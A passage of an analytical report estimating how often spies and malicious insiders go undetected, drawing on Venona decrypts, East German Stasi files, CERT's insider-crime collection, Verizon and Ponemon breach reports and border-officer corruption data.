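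*Venona*, Haynes and Klehr's history of the American project to decrypt Soviet cables, counts 349 US citizens, immigrants and permanent residents who, according to the cables, had covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Most appear only under cover names, and nearly 200 remain unidentified. Of those identified, Haynes and Klehr name six who were prosecuted and write that the others were eased out of government or otherwise neutralised. Their list omits the courier Harry Gold, and a couple of other people went to prison for perjury or contempt of court. Including all of these gives about nine people convicted, less than 3% of the 349.

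The NSA's internal history, also called *Venona*, gives a lower total of about 245 American agents, made up of 145 who were identified and a guess of 100 who were not. The guess is much smaller than the number of unidentified cover names because many of those names belonged to Soviet officers, and most appear three times or fewer. By this estimate, investigators identified 59% of the agents and prosecutors convicted about 4%.

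Roughly half of the agents in the cables were eventually identified, but only a few percent were convicted. The detection fraction as defined here counts only cases that were both found and made public, so it lies between these two figures. Some of the people who escaped prosecution became publicly known anyway because defectors named them in testimony.

The gap between identification and conviction was largely deliberate. The Army shared the decrypted messages with the FBI on condition that the Bureau never reveal them or use them in court (Hatch 2022, *Venona*), so investigators had to find independent evidence or drop the case. Theodore Hall, who had passed on atomic secrets during the war, withstood interrogation and was never charged. Nobody was indicted from two rings of federal employees whose activities the messages confirmed (Theoharis 2002, *The Soviet Espionage Threat*).

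The identified share would also have been far lower without the cables. Venona led to most of the Soviet spies whom American investigators found between 1948 and the mid-1950s, according to Haynes and Klehr. Before that, the FBI depended heavily on Elizabeth Bentley, a Soviet courier who changed sides in 1945 and named more than 150 federal employees. According to Hatch, the FBI had concentrated on German spies during the war. A defector and a mistake in a Soviet code factory exposed the Soviet networks, and ordinary security measures contributed little.

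Both totals probably leave people out. Hatch estimates that the code-breakers read about 2,000 of some 8,000 KGB messages and 500 of 7,000 from Soviet military intelligence. According to the NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), they could read 49% of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% of those from 1942. The internal history argues that the 1944 messages are a good enough sample to include nearly every agent run from New York, since most people spying in 1942 would still have been active two years later. It makes no such claim for Los Angeles, whose messages are unreadable, or for military intelligence. Theoharis thinks the surviving evidence could cover most of what happened or only a small part of it, and that nobody can tell which without the closed Soviet archives.

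Investigators may also have caught a higher share of the real spies, because some of the 349 may not have been spies. Soviet officers gave cover names to people who were not agents, including Roosevelt and Churchill, and they sometimes discussed recruiting people who may never have agreed. Some of the 349 may have been only acquaintances whom an ambitious officer described as agents.

Many of the Soviet agents in wartime Washington were Communists who spied out of conviction, and the government didn't begin comprehensive vetting of its employees until 1947. The Venona decrypts are good evidence that hundreds of people can spy without being caught when hardly anyone is looking for them, but weaker evidence about people who have passed a background investigation and whose employer is alert to espionage.

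### The East German files

East Germany's foreign intelligence service, the HVA, was part of the Stasi, the state security ministry. Its officers destroyed most of its paper files in 1989 and 1990, but the CIA obtained copies of the card indexes that linked agents' real names to file numbers. Archivists later decoded a database listing the reports agents had delivered. Historians who worked on these records estimate that about 1,500 West Germans were working for the HVA at the end of 1988. Around 3,000 were working for the Stasi as a whole, and perhaps 12,000 had done so over four decades.

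No one on the 1988 list had been arrested yet, so the list can't by itself show what fraction of agents were caught. The total of 12,000 agents over forty years allows a rough estimate, because it implies about 300 new agents a year. In the 1980s, West German authorities typically arrested a few dozen suspected spies for Eastern services each year. If 30 of those arrested each year worked for the Stasi, investigators were catching about one agent in ten. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because recruitment varied over time and the number of arrests is approximate.

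Even a major defection exposed only a small part of the network. Werner Stiller, an officer in the HVA, East Germany's foreign intelligence service, fled to the West in 1979 with names and documents. A few dozen agents were arrested or escaped to the East, about 2% of the HVA's West German agents, assuming it had as many in 1979 as in 1988. After German reunification, prosecutors had the card indexes and the help of former Stasi officers. They investigated nearly 3,000 West Germans, but courts convicted only about 250. In many of the other cases, the time limit for prosecution had passed or the evidence was too weak.

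Some of the agents had passed serious vetting. Gabriele Gast was already working for the Stasi when she joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service in 1973, and she rose to a senior post analysing Soviet affairs. Rainer Rupp worked at NATO headquarters from 1977 and gave the HVA some of the alliance's most sensitive plans. Gast was arrested in 1990, after a former Stasi officer exposed her, and Rupp was arrested in 1993. Both might have retired without being caught if East Germany had survived.

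But many of the 12,000 were students, business people or party members who had no access to secrets and reported on people they knew. East Germany could also recruit among people who shared its language and often had relatives there. A foreign service trying to recruit cleared Americans has fewer of these advantages.

### Estimating the number nobody has seen

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later take a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This method is called capture–recapture, and epidemiologists apply it to groups such as drug users by comparing two lists of names. If the lists contain A and B people and C people appear on both, the estimated total is:

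**total = A × B ÷ C**

Suppose that defectors name 40 spies, routine monitoring finds 30, and 12 people are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. The two lists together contain 58 people, so 42 spies would remain unknown.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, that everyone has the same chance of appearing on a given list, that names can be matched and that the population doesn't change. Spies violate all of these. An arrest ends a spy's career, so monitoring can't independently find someone whom a defector has already exposed. A defector's tip also prompts surveillance, so one tip puts the same person on both lists. And people start and stop spying while the lists are being compiled.

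The estimate is too low when some spies are more likely to be listed than others. If 50 volunteers each had a 60% chance of appearing on each list, and 50 careful recruits each had a 10% chance, each list would contain about 35 people, with 18 or 19 on both. The formula would give a total of about 66 spies instead of 100, because the volunteers appear on both lists so often that the lists seem more complete than they are.

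Bentley's names and the Venona cables are the closest thing to two lists of American spies. If 140 of the 150 people she named were among the 349 in the cables, the capture-recapture formula would give a total of about 370. If only 100 were, it would give about 520. Nobody knows the true overlap, because some of the people she named could appear in the cables under unidentified cover names. Theoharis criticises Haynes and Klehr for suggesting this about three of them. The lists are also not independent, since Bentley worked for the same KGB networks that sent the telegrams. Agents of Soviet military intelligence could easily be missing from both.

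### Cases that stay secret

Classified cases and quiet dismissals also lower the detection fraction. A government may let a spy resign because a trial would reveal how it caught him or confirm the value of what he took.

A count of espionage convictions would miss William Weisband, one of the most damaging spies of the period. He was a Russian linguist at the Army's code-breaking centre and told the Soviets about Venona. Investigators learned about him from another Soviet agent in 1950. He denied spying and was convicted only of contempt for refusing to appear before a grand jury.

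The detection fraction is the share of spies whom investigators find, multiplied by the share of those cases that become public. If investigators find half of all spies and 60% of those cases become public, the fraction is 0.3. The second share was perhaps 6% for the Venona agents, counting only those who were convicted. It has probably been much higher since the late 1970s, when the government became more willing to prosecute, but no public source gives a figure.

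The fraction of leakers who are identified should be estimated separately from the fraction of spies, because a leak is public even when the leaker is unknown. Investigators identified about one suspect for every eleven leaks that agencies referred to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009.

### The corrected rate

The table shows the known rates of espionage divided by several detection fractions. All rates are per million person-years. The last column applies the rate since 1990 to today's roughly 4.1 million cleared people.

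| Detection fraction | All cleared, 1980s | All cleared, since 1990 | Top Secret, 1980s | Top Secret, since 1990 | New spies a year today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (known rate) | 1.3 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 1/2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 1/5 | 6.5 | 2 | 20 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 1/20 | 26 | 8 | 78 | 18 | 33 |
| 1/100 | 130 | 40 | 390 | 90 | 160 |

It is very hard to believe that only 1 in 100 spies is caught. That would mean 160 new spies a year among cleared Americans. If each lasted five years, about 800 would be active at once, more than twice as many as Haynes and Klehr found in the wartime cables. Those cables date from a time when there was little vetting and spies could be recruited from a large Communist movement.

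An estimate that 1 in 20 spies are found also looks too low for the Cold War. PERSEREC knows of 101 cleared people who began spying between 1947 and 1989, so at that rate there would have been about 2,000 in all. After 1989, the United States learned much more about its old adversaries from defectors, former officers and captured files. The East German indexes led the FBI to Kurt Stand, Theresa Squillacote and James Clark, whom it arrested in 1997, and Soviet sources exposed Lipka and Hanssen. But these sources revealed few new cases, and if nearly 2,000 spies had still been hidden, they should have revealed many more. Most Soviet intelligence archives are still closed, which limits this argument.

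A fraction of one half would mean that investigators find most spies and that most of those cases become public. That is plausible for volunteers, many of whom fail at the first attempt, but it seems optimistic for recruits, given the estimate of one in ten from West Germany. One fifth is a reasonable working figure for a mixture of volunteers and recruits. At one fifth, a group of 1,000 Top Secret holders would have a spy about every 220 years at the rate since 1990, or every 50 years at the rate of the 1980s. At one twentieth, the intervals would be about 56 and 13 years.

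The fraction of spies who are caught may be lower today than during the Cold War. China has become the most common recipient of American secrets, and no outsider has seen its intelligence archives or Cuba's. Between 2010 and 2012, China killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA sources. Such sources have exposed about half of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage, so losing them in one country could greatly reduce the chance of catching that country's spies.

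The number of betrayals may have changed as well. Heuer, writing in the years after the Cold War, expected them to become more common because databases let one person take far more than a filing cabinet did, there were more foreign buyers, and job insecurity had weakened loyalty to employers. He also thought it was easier to justify selling secrets when national survival no longer seemed to be at stake. But the known rate stayed at about 0.4 or 0.5 per million through the 1990s and 2000s. Heuer may have been wrong, or betrayals may have increased while investigators caught a smaller share of them, and we can't tell which from the known cases.

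## The CERT collection of insider crimes at work

Most people who betray an employer are not spies and hold no clearance. The best-known research collection of their crimes contains more than 3,000 cases and belongs to CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The cases show in some detail how and when employees steal trade secrets and who benefits. Researchers can't use them to estimate how often employees steal, because CERT collected cases that had already come to light and had no count of the people who could have committed such crimes.

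### How CERT gathered its cases

In 2001 CERT and the US Secret Service began a joint study of insiders who had misused their employers' computer systems between 1996 and 2002. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), the first report, describes the method and covers 23 incidents at banks and other financial firms. The researchers searched news archives and court databases, and added computer fraud cases the Secret Service had investigated. For each case they answered several hundred questions about the insider, the technique, the damage and the employer's response, working backwards from the harm to the moment the insider first had the idea. They also interviewed people at eight companies and 17 police or prosecuting agencies, as well as two of the offenders.

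The joint study covered 150 crimes, according to the Software Engineering Institute (2008). CERT's staff kept adding cases and had more than 550 by early 2011. *Insider Threat Database Structure*, an appendix to CERT's 2012 book, lists more than 700, and Gardner and colleagues give more than 3,000 for 2021. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat* page still gave that last figure in 2024.

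Growth this large mainly reflects how much cataloguing CERT did. CERT also widened its definition. In 2011 it was studying only intentional acts, but by 2021 it was classifying cases as malicious or unintentional, so some of the 3,000 insiders were just careless.

The criteria for including a case have also varied. Gardner and colleagues require a conviction or a finding of liability, but earlier reports were less strict. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in the second *Insider Threat Study* report, describe a city employee who deleted files after missing a promotion and was allowed to resign without charges. Spooner, Cappelli and colleagues (2009), in *Spotlight On*, include several people who were still awaiting trial.

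CERT sorts the cases by type of crime. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) counts 168 frauds, 120 acts of sabotage, 83 thefts of intellectual property and 42 miscellaneous cases, and excludes espionage. Fraud often involves clerks who change records or sell personal data. Saboteurs tend to be technical staff with control over important systems, and thieves of intellectual property are typically scientists, engineers or salespeople. Only the 83 thefts, a fifth of these cases, resemble the theft of model weights.

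### Who steals trade secrets

Hanley and colleagues examined 50 of the thefts. Engineers and scientists committed 44% of them, managers 18%, salespeople 14% and programmers 10%. The most common methods were work email and removable media, at 30% each, followed by remote access to the network at 28%. The researchers had picked cases likely to leave traces on a computer, so the sample probably includes too few thefts of paper documents.

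These percentages don't show that engineers are more dishonest than salespeople, because engineers have access to designs and source code, and nobody counted how many engineers and salespeople the victim organizations employed.

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) is the most detailed study. It analyses 48 thefts that US prosecutors took to court and that were documented well enough to reconstruct. In 27 of them, the insider acted mainly alone, usually to take something to a new job or a side business. In the other 21, the insider either led a scheme or followed someone else's lead.

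| | Mainly alone (27) | Leader involved (21) | All 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% | 23% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Stole from their own area of work | 74% | 86% | 79% |
| Had helped to develop what they stole | 37% | 62% | 48% |
| Had signed an agreement on intellectual property | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| Actively deceived the employer | 22% | 43% | 31% |
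| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% | 56% |

Many who acted alone seem to have considered the material partly theirs. More than a third of them had no specific plan for it and took it in case it became useful. In thefts with a leader, about half of the thieves meant to build a competing product or win over the victim's clients, and 38% were helping a new employer. Only 10% sold what they took.

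The timing of the thefts is the most useful finding for an employer. At the time of the theft, 65% of the 48 had already accepted another job or started a competing company. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and 100 of them leave each year. Their final months add up to about 8 person-years out of 1,000. If 56% of thefts happen in those months, an employee is about 150 times as likely to steal on any given day of the final month as on any other day. This ratio depends on the assumed turnover but not on the number of thefts.

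Recorded thefts may cluster around departures partly because employers look more closely at people who are leaving. Spooner and colleagues describe a researcher who downloaded more than ten times as many documents as the next heaviest user of his company's database. The company investigated only after he announced that he was joining a competitor. An employer may never investigate someone who copies the same files but stays in the job.

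### Foreign recipients

Twelve of the 48 thefts, or 25%, were meant to benefit a foreign company or government. Their average cost was more than four times that of the domestic thefts. Spooner and colleagues had earlier found only ten thefts for foreign beneficiaries among more than 300 cases, or about 3%, but those cases also included fraud and sabotage. All ten thieves were scientists or computer engineers.

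Even in these ten cases, the motives were mostly commercial. Six people were taking material to a new employer abroad, and four were starting a business, two of them with money from a foreign government. The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets while setting up a company in China, is similar. A count of spies working for foreign intelligence services could easily miss such people.

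The 25% is rough. Even if the 48 cases were a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 15% to 39%. The sample isn't random, and prosecutors and reporters probably pay more attention to a theft when the secrets go abroad.

Outsiders actively recruited the insider in a quarter of the 48 cases. The share was 14% among the roughly 1,100 malicious insiders covered by the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), which includes fraud and sabotage, and 40% among PERSEREC's spies who began after 1990. Most corporate thieves seem to act without being recruited, though recruits may be undercounted if they are harder to catch, as they are among spies.

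### The missing system administrators

*The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, a 2012 book by Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak, reports that no system administrator in the collection had stolen intellectual property, even though administrators can often read everything on a network. A few other IT staff had stolen it. Moore and colleagues found that none of the 48 thieves they studied had used privileged access, the kind given to administrators.

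The book warns that administrators may be stealing undetected. They often control the logs that would expose them. Many of the known thefts were discovered without technical monitoring, because a customer or co-worker noticed something or a new competitor suddenly appeared. In one case, former colleagues recognised their own product on a thief's stand at a trade show. An administrator who gave files to a foreign government would leave fewer such clues.

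The absence of administrators could also be due to chance. If administrators made up 2% of the people in a position to steal, and stole as often as everyone else, a set of 83 thefts would include none by administrators about 19% of the time. So the finding is only weak evidence that administrators are safer than engineers, and it doesn't justify watching them less.

### Why 3,000 cases do not give a rate

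It is tempting to divide CERT's total by the size of the workforce. Taking the US workforce as a round 150 million, twenty years of collecting gives:

**3,000 cases ÷ (20 years × 150 million people) = 1 per million person-years**

This is close to the known rate of espionage among cleared people in the 1980s, 1.3 per million. The similarity is a coincidence, and it does not show that ordinary employees betray their employers about as often as cleared people betray their country.

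The rate depends on which cases are counted. The institute's 2019 figures cover only malicious insiders in domestic cases that were not dismissed or settled out of court. Dividing those 1,100 people by 18 years of the same workforce gives 0.4 per million, which happens to match the espionage rate since 1990. The rate also depends on when it is calculated. The 550 cases CERT had after its first ten years give 0.4 per million, while the roughly 2,450 it added in the next ten give 1.6, though nothing suggests that insider crime quadrupled.

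Unlike PERSEREC's staff, who tried to find every publicly known American spy, CERT's researchers never claimed to have collected every insider crime, and they could use only cases with enough public information to code. Randazzo and colleagues state that their study cannot support conclusions about cases that were not known or reported. The joint project planned a separate review of how common insider crime was, which the case studies were not designed to measure.

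In a survey that Hanley and colleagues cite, organisations handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. Only the other 28% could have entered the collection, which also misses any crime the employer never noticed. Suppose that employers notice half of all insider crimes, and that CERT finds one in ten of the cases that go to the police or the courts. The collection would then contain 1.4% of all insider crimes, and the true rate would be about 70 per million. If CERT finds half of those cases instead, the true rate would be about 14 per million. Both fractions for CERT are invented, and no evidence in the collection favours one over the other.

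The denominator is no better, because it includes bus drivers and waiters who have no trade secrets to steal. A company calculating its own rate would also have to count people who aren't its employees, because 20% of the insiders in the Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) were contractors or worked for another business partner.

### What the collection can support

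The cases describe people who stole and were caught. Most departing employees don't steal, even though most known thieves were about to leave. If the firm with 100 departures a year had one theft every ten years, about 1 departing employee in 1,800 would steal in the final month. A security team can reasonably use CERT's profile to decide when to look and which files to watch, but not to estimate how many thieves it employs. Moore and colleagues are more cautious, and warn that their findings cannot be generalised with any confidence to other thefts of the same kind.

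The collection also shows that at least 83 thefts of intellectual property had come to light by 2011, and at least 1,100 malicious insiders by 2019. Any claim that such crimes hardly ever happen has to be consistent with these counts. The true numbers are probably far higher, and the counts would rise if CERT hired more staff to search court records.

A separate "CERT dataset" causes further confusion. Researchers use this synthetic dataset to test software that detects insiders. Its employees are simulated and its incidents are scripted, as *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) explains. One version covers 1,000 employees over 18 months, and *Insight-LLM* (2025) notes that experts inserted abnormal activity for 70 of them. That 7% is a design choice, made to give the software something to find. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework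 Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) mistakenly describes the same version as a real enterprise dataset.

Better data may come from employers. CERT has developed the Insider Incident Data Exchange Standard (IIDES), a common format for recording incidents, which can be downloaded from the Software Engineering Institute's *IIDES Repository* (2024). According to GovEvents' *New Data Exchange Standard Eases Insider Incident Data Collection*, organisations can use the format to anonymise their cases and share them. The shared cases could include some that employers now handle privately. To calculate a rate, researchers would still need the number of person-years of access, including those at organisations with no incidents.

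## What industry breach reports say about malicious insiders

Two widely quoted annual reports use data on insiders supplied by employers. Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes the share of data breaches that insiders cause, which doesn't give a rate per person. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, publishes the number of insider incidents per organisation, which implies roughly 400 malicious incidents per million employees a year. That is about a thousand times the known rate of espionage among cleared Americans since 1990, probably mostly because Ponemon counts much less serious acts.

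### Verizon's shares of breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers November 2024 to October 2025 and draws on almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. Internal actors, including contractors and interns, were involved in 12% of 22,345 breaches, down from 18% in the previous edition.

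Most of the insiders in Verizon's breach report made mistakes. Verizon attributes 1,750 breaches to errors, such as sending a file to the wrong person or leaving a database open to the internet. Another 766 involved "privilege misuse", the deliberate abuse of legitimate access. Privilege misuse accounts for 3% of all breaches in the report, compared with 7% and 8% in the two earlier editions.

Even the 766 breaches include many by people who meant no harm. Verizon gives convenience as the motive in 60% of them. Its example is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home, much like the analyst who takes a secret file home for the weekend. Money was a motive in 33% of the cases, espionage in 4% and a grudge in 4%. If those percentages hold for all 766, about 250 breaches involved insiders who wanted money and about 30 involved espionage, which for Verizon includes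 taking proprietary data to a competitor.

Verizon's breakdown of offenders by job covers only 89 cases, so these details may rest on a small part of the data. Verizon also classes former employees as external, so it counts someone who copies files on his last day as an insider but not someone who logs in with an old password a week later, whereas CISA would count both.

### Why a smaller share can mean more cases

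Verizon reports insider cases as a share of all breaches, not as a rate per person-year. If hackers broke into twice as many companies next year, the insider share would fall by almost half even if employees behaved as before.

Something similar happened in the 2026 edition, where the internal share fell from 18% to 12% because external breaches almost doubled, from about 10,000 to nearly 20,000. The number of internal cases rose by about a fifth, from roughly 2,200 (18% of about 12,200 breaches) to about 2,700 (12% of 22,345). If the external total had stayed at 10,000, the internal share would have risen to 21%.

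Much of the increase in breaches by outsiders came from changes in how Verizon gathers data. It added contributors and collected more cases in bulk from public extortion and espionage campaigns and from ransomware gangs' activity. These gangs often publish their victims' names to force them to pay, whereas an employee who steals a customer list has good reason to keep quiet. Bulk collection therefore adds many outsiders and few insiders.

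Deliberate misuse shows the same pattern. Its share fell by half, but the number of cases fell by perhaps a tenth, if at all, to about 850 (7 percent of 12,200). Verizon attributes the decline partly to changes in who contributes data and how well they can detect malicious insiders.

The insider share of breaches is also an unreliable way to compare the trustworthiness of staff in different industries. Internal actors appear in 22% of breaches in education, 19% in healthcare, 5% in manufacturing and 1% in construction, but trustworthiness is unlikely to vary that much. Verizon warns that industries have different reporting rules. Heavy ransomware activity also lowers an industry's insider share, regardless of how its staff behave, because it adds external breaches to the total.

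Calculating a rate from Verizon's data would require knowing how many people worked at the organisations its contributors watch, including organisations that had no breach. Verizon doesn't publish that number, and it doesn't know the victim organisation's size in 15,006 of 22,625 breaches.

Breach counts also miss malicious insiders who don't leak anything. North Korean IT workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs, often with an accomplice who keeps the employer's laptop in the right country. Verizon estimates that they used about 15,000 identities. If each worker used three to five at a time, there were 3,000 to 5,000 workers, though Verizon stresses that this is very uncertain. Nearly all the known activity was aimed at earning wages for the regime, so a worker may do the job he was hired for and never cause a breach, even though he got his access by deceiving his employer.

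### Ponemon's counts per organisation

The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which DTEX sponsored, covers 354 organisations and 7,490 incidents. The average organisation had 13.8 incidents involving negligent insiders, 6.3 involving malicious insiders and 5.3 in which an outsider stole someone's credentials. The credential thefts don't belong in a count of insiders.

The three averages add up to 25.4, matching the total in DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), but 7,490 incidents divided by 354 organisations is only 21.2. Earlier editions help show when the two figures began to differ.

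| Edition | Organisations | Incidents | Incidents ÷ organisations | Sum of the published averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 156 | 3,269 | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| 2020 | 204 | 4,716 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 2022 | 278 | 6,803 | 24.5 | 25.8 |
| 2026 | 354 | 7,490 | 21.2 | 25.4 |

The Ponemon Institute's *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020) gives average incidents per organisation that match its totals for every type of incident. The institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* (2022) gives an average of 5.7 credential thefts, but 1,247 thefts across 278 organisations is 4.5. By 2026 the averages and totals disagree for all three types. Malicious insiders caused 27% of the 7,490 incidents, which is about 2,020 incidents or 5.7 per organisation, rather than the published 6.3.

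Ponemon doesn't explain the difference. Each average may leave out organisations that had no incidents of that type. If so, about 320 of the 354 organisations had a malicious incident, which is plausible, but only about 290 had a negligent one, which is odd because negligent incidents are the most common type.

The study's headline estimate, that insider incidents cost each organisation $19.5 million a year, depends on which incident figures are used. Multiplying the published averages by the cost per incident reproduces that estimate, but using the incident total instead gives about $16.2 million.

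It also affects the trend. Ponemon (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*, concludes that organisations are making no progress in reducing the frequency of incidents, and reports that the share with more than 20 a year rose from 57% to 68% in one year. Yet incidents per organisation, calculated from the totals, fell from 24.5 in the 2022 edition to 23.8 in the Ponemon Institute's *Cost Of Insider Risks Global Report* (2023) and 21.2 in 2026, almost exactly the 2018 level.

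The mismatch has little effect on a rate of malicious incidents. Replacing 6.3 with 5.7 lowers the rate by about a tenth, and the other problems are far larger.

### From organisations to employees

An average of 6.3 incidents is a much higher rate per employee in a small company than in a large one. The table gives this rate and compares it with the known rate of espionage since 1990, 0.4 per million person-years.

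| Employees | Malicious incidents per million person-years | Multiple of the known espionage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,300 | about 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 630 | about 1,600 |
| 75,000 | 84 | about 200 |

Choosing among these rows requires the sizes of the organisations. In the Ponemon Institute's 2020 sample, 29% had no more than 1,000 employees, 21% had up to 5,000, 18% had up to 10,000, 16% had up to 25,000, 10% had up to 75,000 and 6% had more. Taking a figure near the middle of each band, and 100,000 for the largest, gives an average of about 16,000 employees. If the 2026 sample has a similar mix, the rate for all its employees together is:

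**6.3 incidents ÷ 16,000 person-years = about 390 per million person-years**

This is one malicious incident a year for every 2,500 employees. The true figure for the sample could easily be 300 or 500, because the largest companies employ most of the people and nobody outside Ponemon knows exactly how large they are. The rate is also slightly too high because the incidents include contractors, who may not be in the headcount.

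A more basic reason to distrust any rate per employee from these surveys is that incidents don't rise in proportion to company size. If employees everywhere turned on their employers at about the same rate, a company with 75,000 staff would have about 150 times as many incidents as one with 500. In the 2020 sample, company size explained only about a fifth of the variation in incidents, and no company reported more than 45. Costs don't rise in proportion to size either. In 2026, organisations with fewer than 500 employees spent an average of $8.9 million a year on insider incidents, or more than $17,000 per employee. Those with over 75,000 spent $28.4 million, or less than $400 per employee.

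Small firms are unlikely to lose $17,000 per employee to insiders every year. More likely, respondents report roughly as many incidents as a security team can investigate, or as many as seem reasonable for a company like theirs. If so, the count depends more on the security team than on the workforce.

### Why the rate is so much higher than for espionage

Ponemon included only organisations that had at least one material insider incident in the past year, so its average is too high for organisations in general, but probably not by a factor of hundreds. In another Ponemon survey, for the security company OPSWAT, 61% of organisations had suffered file-related breaches caused by negligent or malicious insiders within two years, according to BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises*. If 61% of organisations averaged 6.3 malicious incidents and the rest had none, the overall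 average would be 3.8. Even if only one organisation in ten met Ponemon's criterion, the average would be 0.6, and the rate per employee would still be about a hundred times the known espionage rate.

Ponemon defines malicious insiders more broadly than PERSEREC does, as people who use their access to data for "harmful, unethical or illegal activities". Respondents in the Ponemon Institute's 2022 edition most often mentioned emailing sensitive data to outsiders (74%), but 60% mentioned looking at sensitive data unrelated to the person's job, and 41% mentioned logging in outside usual hours. Some of these are warning signs rather than betrayals. PERSEREC's database includes only cases with a conviction for espionage or similarly strong evidence.

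Verizon's data has a higher threshold than Ponemon's and a much smaller share of malicious cases. Ponemon treats ignoring security policy as negligence, so it would count most of Verizon's convenience cases as negligent. Reclassifying them leaves about 300 malicious breaches out of roughly 2,500 caused by error or misuse, or 12%. Excluding credential theft, malicious insiders cause 34% of the incidents in Ponemon's data. Either many of Ponemon's malicious incidents never become breaches, or Verizon's contributors fail to recognise malice.

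Costs also suggest that Ponemon's incidents are less severe. A malicious incident in the 2026 study costs an average of $742,125, slightly less than a negligent one. IBM's 2025 data breach report puts a malicious insider incident at $4.92 million, according to Carrier Management (2026), which is more than six times Ponemon's figure. Both figures are estimates, and Ponemon's are especially rough. In 2022, its interviewers asked people to estimate costs by marking a point on a line between two limits, and then scaled up four weeks of costs to a full year.

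One person can also cause several incidents. Verizon's contributors have repeatedly found that a small group of employees commits a large share of policy violations. If each malicious insider caused three incidents a year, 6.3 incidents would come from about two people.

Together, these corrections explain only part of the gap. Applying the 61% adjustment to 390 per million leaves about 240, and assuming three incidents per person reduces that to 80. If 28% of cases reached the police or the courts, as in the survey that Hanley and colleagues cite, about 22 people per million would become known each year, still more than fifty times the known espionage rate. The rest of the difference must come from the acts and the people. Copying a sales database is easier, more common and less dangerous than selling secrets to a foreign government, and most of these employees never went through a background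 investigation. Three incidents per person is only a guess, so 22 is too rough to use as an estimate of corporate theft.

DTEX has a commercial interest in a high count because it sells software that monitors employees. Its press release claims that insider risk programmes prevented an average of seven incidents and saved $8.2 million per organisation. In an interview for Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*, DTEX's technology chief, Raj Koo, credited monitoring and education with cutting the time to contain an incident from 81 days to 67. The survey found that the average time fell between two years, but this can't show that monitoring and education caused the drop.

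DTEX's sponsorship doesn't seem to have changed the malicious share much. Ponemon ran the research, and the share was 23% in 2020 and 26% in 2022, when other companies were the sponsors. The sponsorship doesn't mean that anyone invented the numbers, but a company that sells monitoring has little reason to ask for a narrower definition or to pay for interviews with organisations that had no incidents.

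Most articles about the institute's work understate its caveats. In its 2022 edition, the institute warns that its sampling is not scientific and that readers cannot apply margins of error to the results. It also says the sample probably leans towards companies with more mature security programmes. Such companies may suffer fewer thefts, but they also notice a larger share of them, so the direction of the error is unclear.

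### What an unselected sample would need

To give a usable rate, a survey would need to choose organisations at random and include those with no incidents. It would record how many people, including contractors, had access to the material in question, and for how long. It would count offenders rather than incidents, and separate confirmed theft from suspicious behaviour. The researchers would also need to know which organisations declined to take part, because those with something embarrassing to report might refuse.

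Estimating the rate of malicious insiders would require a large sample. If serious theft of company secrets occurs at 10 per million person-years, 100 organisations with 10,000 employees each would produce about ten cases in a year, and an estimate based on ten cases has an interval of about 5 to 18 per million. If such theft were as rare as known espionage, ten cases would require 25 million person-years, or 2,500 such organisations for a year. A sample of 354 organisations is therefore far too small to study rare betrayals, though it is large enough to study common misconduct.

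Monitoring companies may already have better data than they publish. Verizon cites a finding by NetClean, whose software runs on nearly 270,000 work computers, that about 1 in 500 employees had opened extremist or exploitative material that could expose them to blackmail. The denominator includes all the employees who did nothing wrong, although the figure doesn't measure betrayal. DTEX and its competitors could calculate a similar rate for confirmed theft by dividing the number of thieves by the number of people they monitor. Their customers wouldn't be a random sample either. In the Ponemon Institute's 2022 edition, 57% of respondents said that past incidents, at their own organisation or at a peer, were the main reason for having an insider threat programme.

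## Arrest and removal rates in other screened workforces

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) staffs border crossings and patrols the land between them. Unlike the industry breach reports, its records include both the size of the workforce and the number of employees arrested for corruption. From 2005 to 2012, the authorities arrested or indicted about 240 employees per million each year for the most serious kind of corruption, such as letting drug shipments through. That is roughly 600 times the known rate of espionage among cleared Americans since 1990. Loose definitions inflate Ponemon's counts, but they can't explain this gap, because courts convicted most of the people charged. The known rate of crime for profit among American police officers is similar, but those officers mostly steal or defraud rather than sell something to an outsider.

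### Border officers and the smugglers who recruit them

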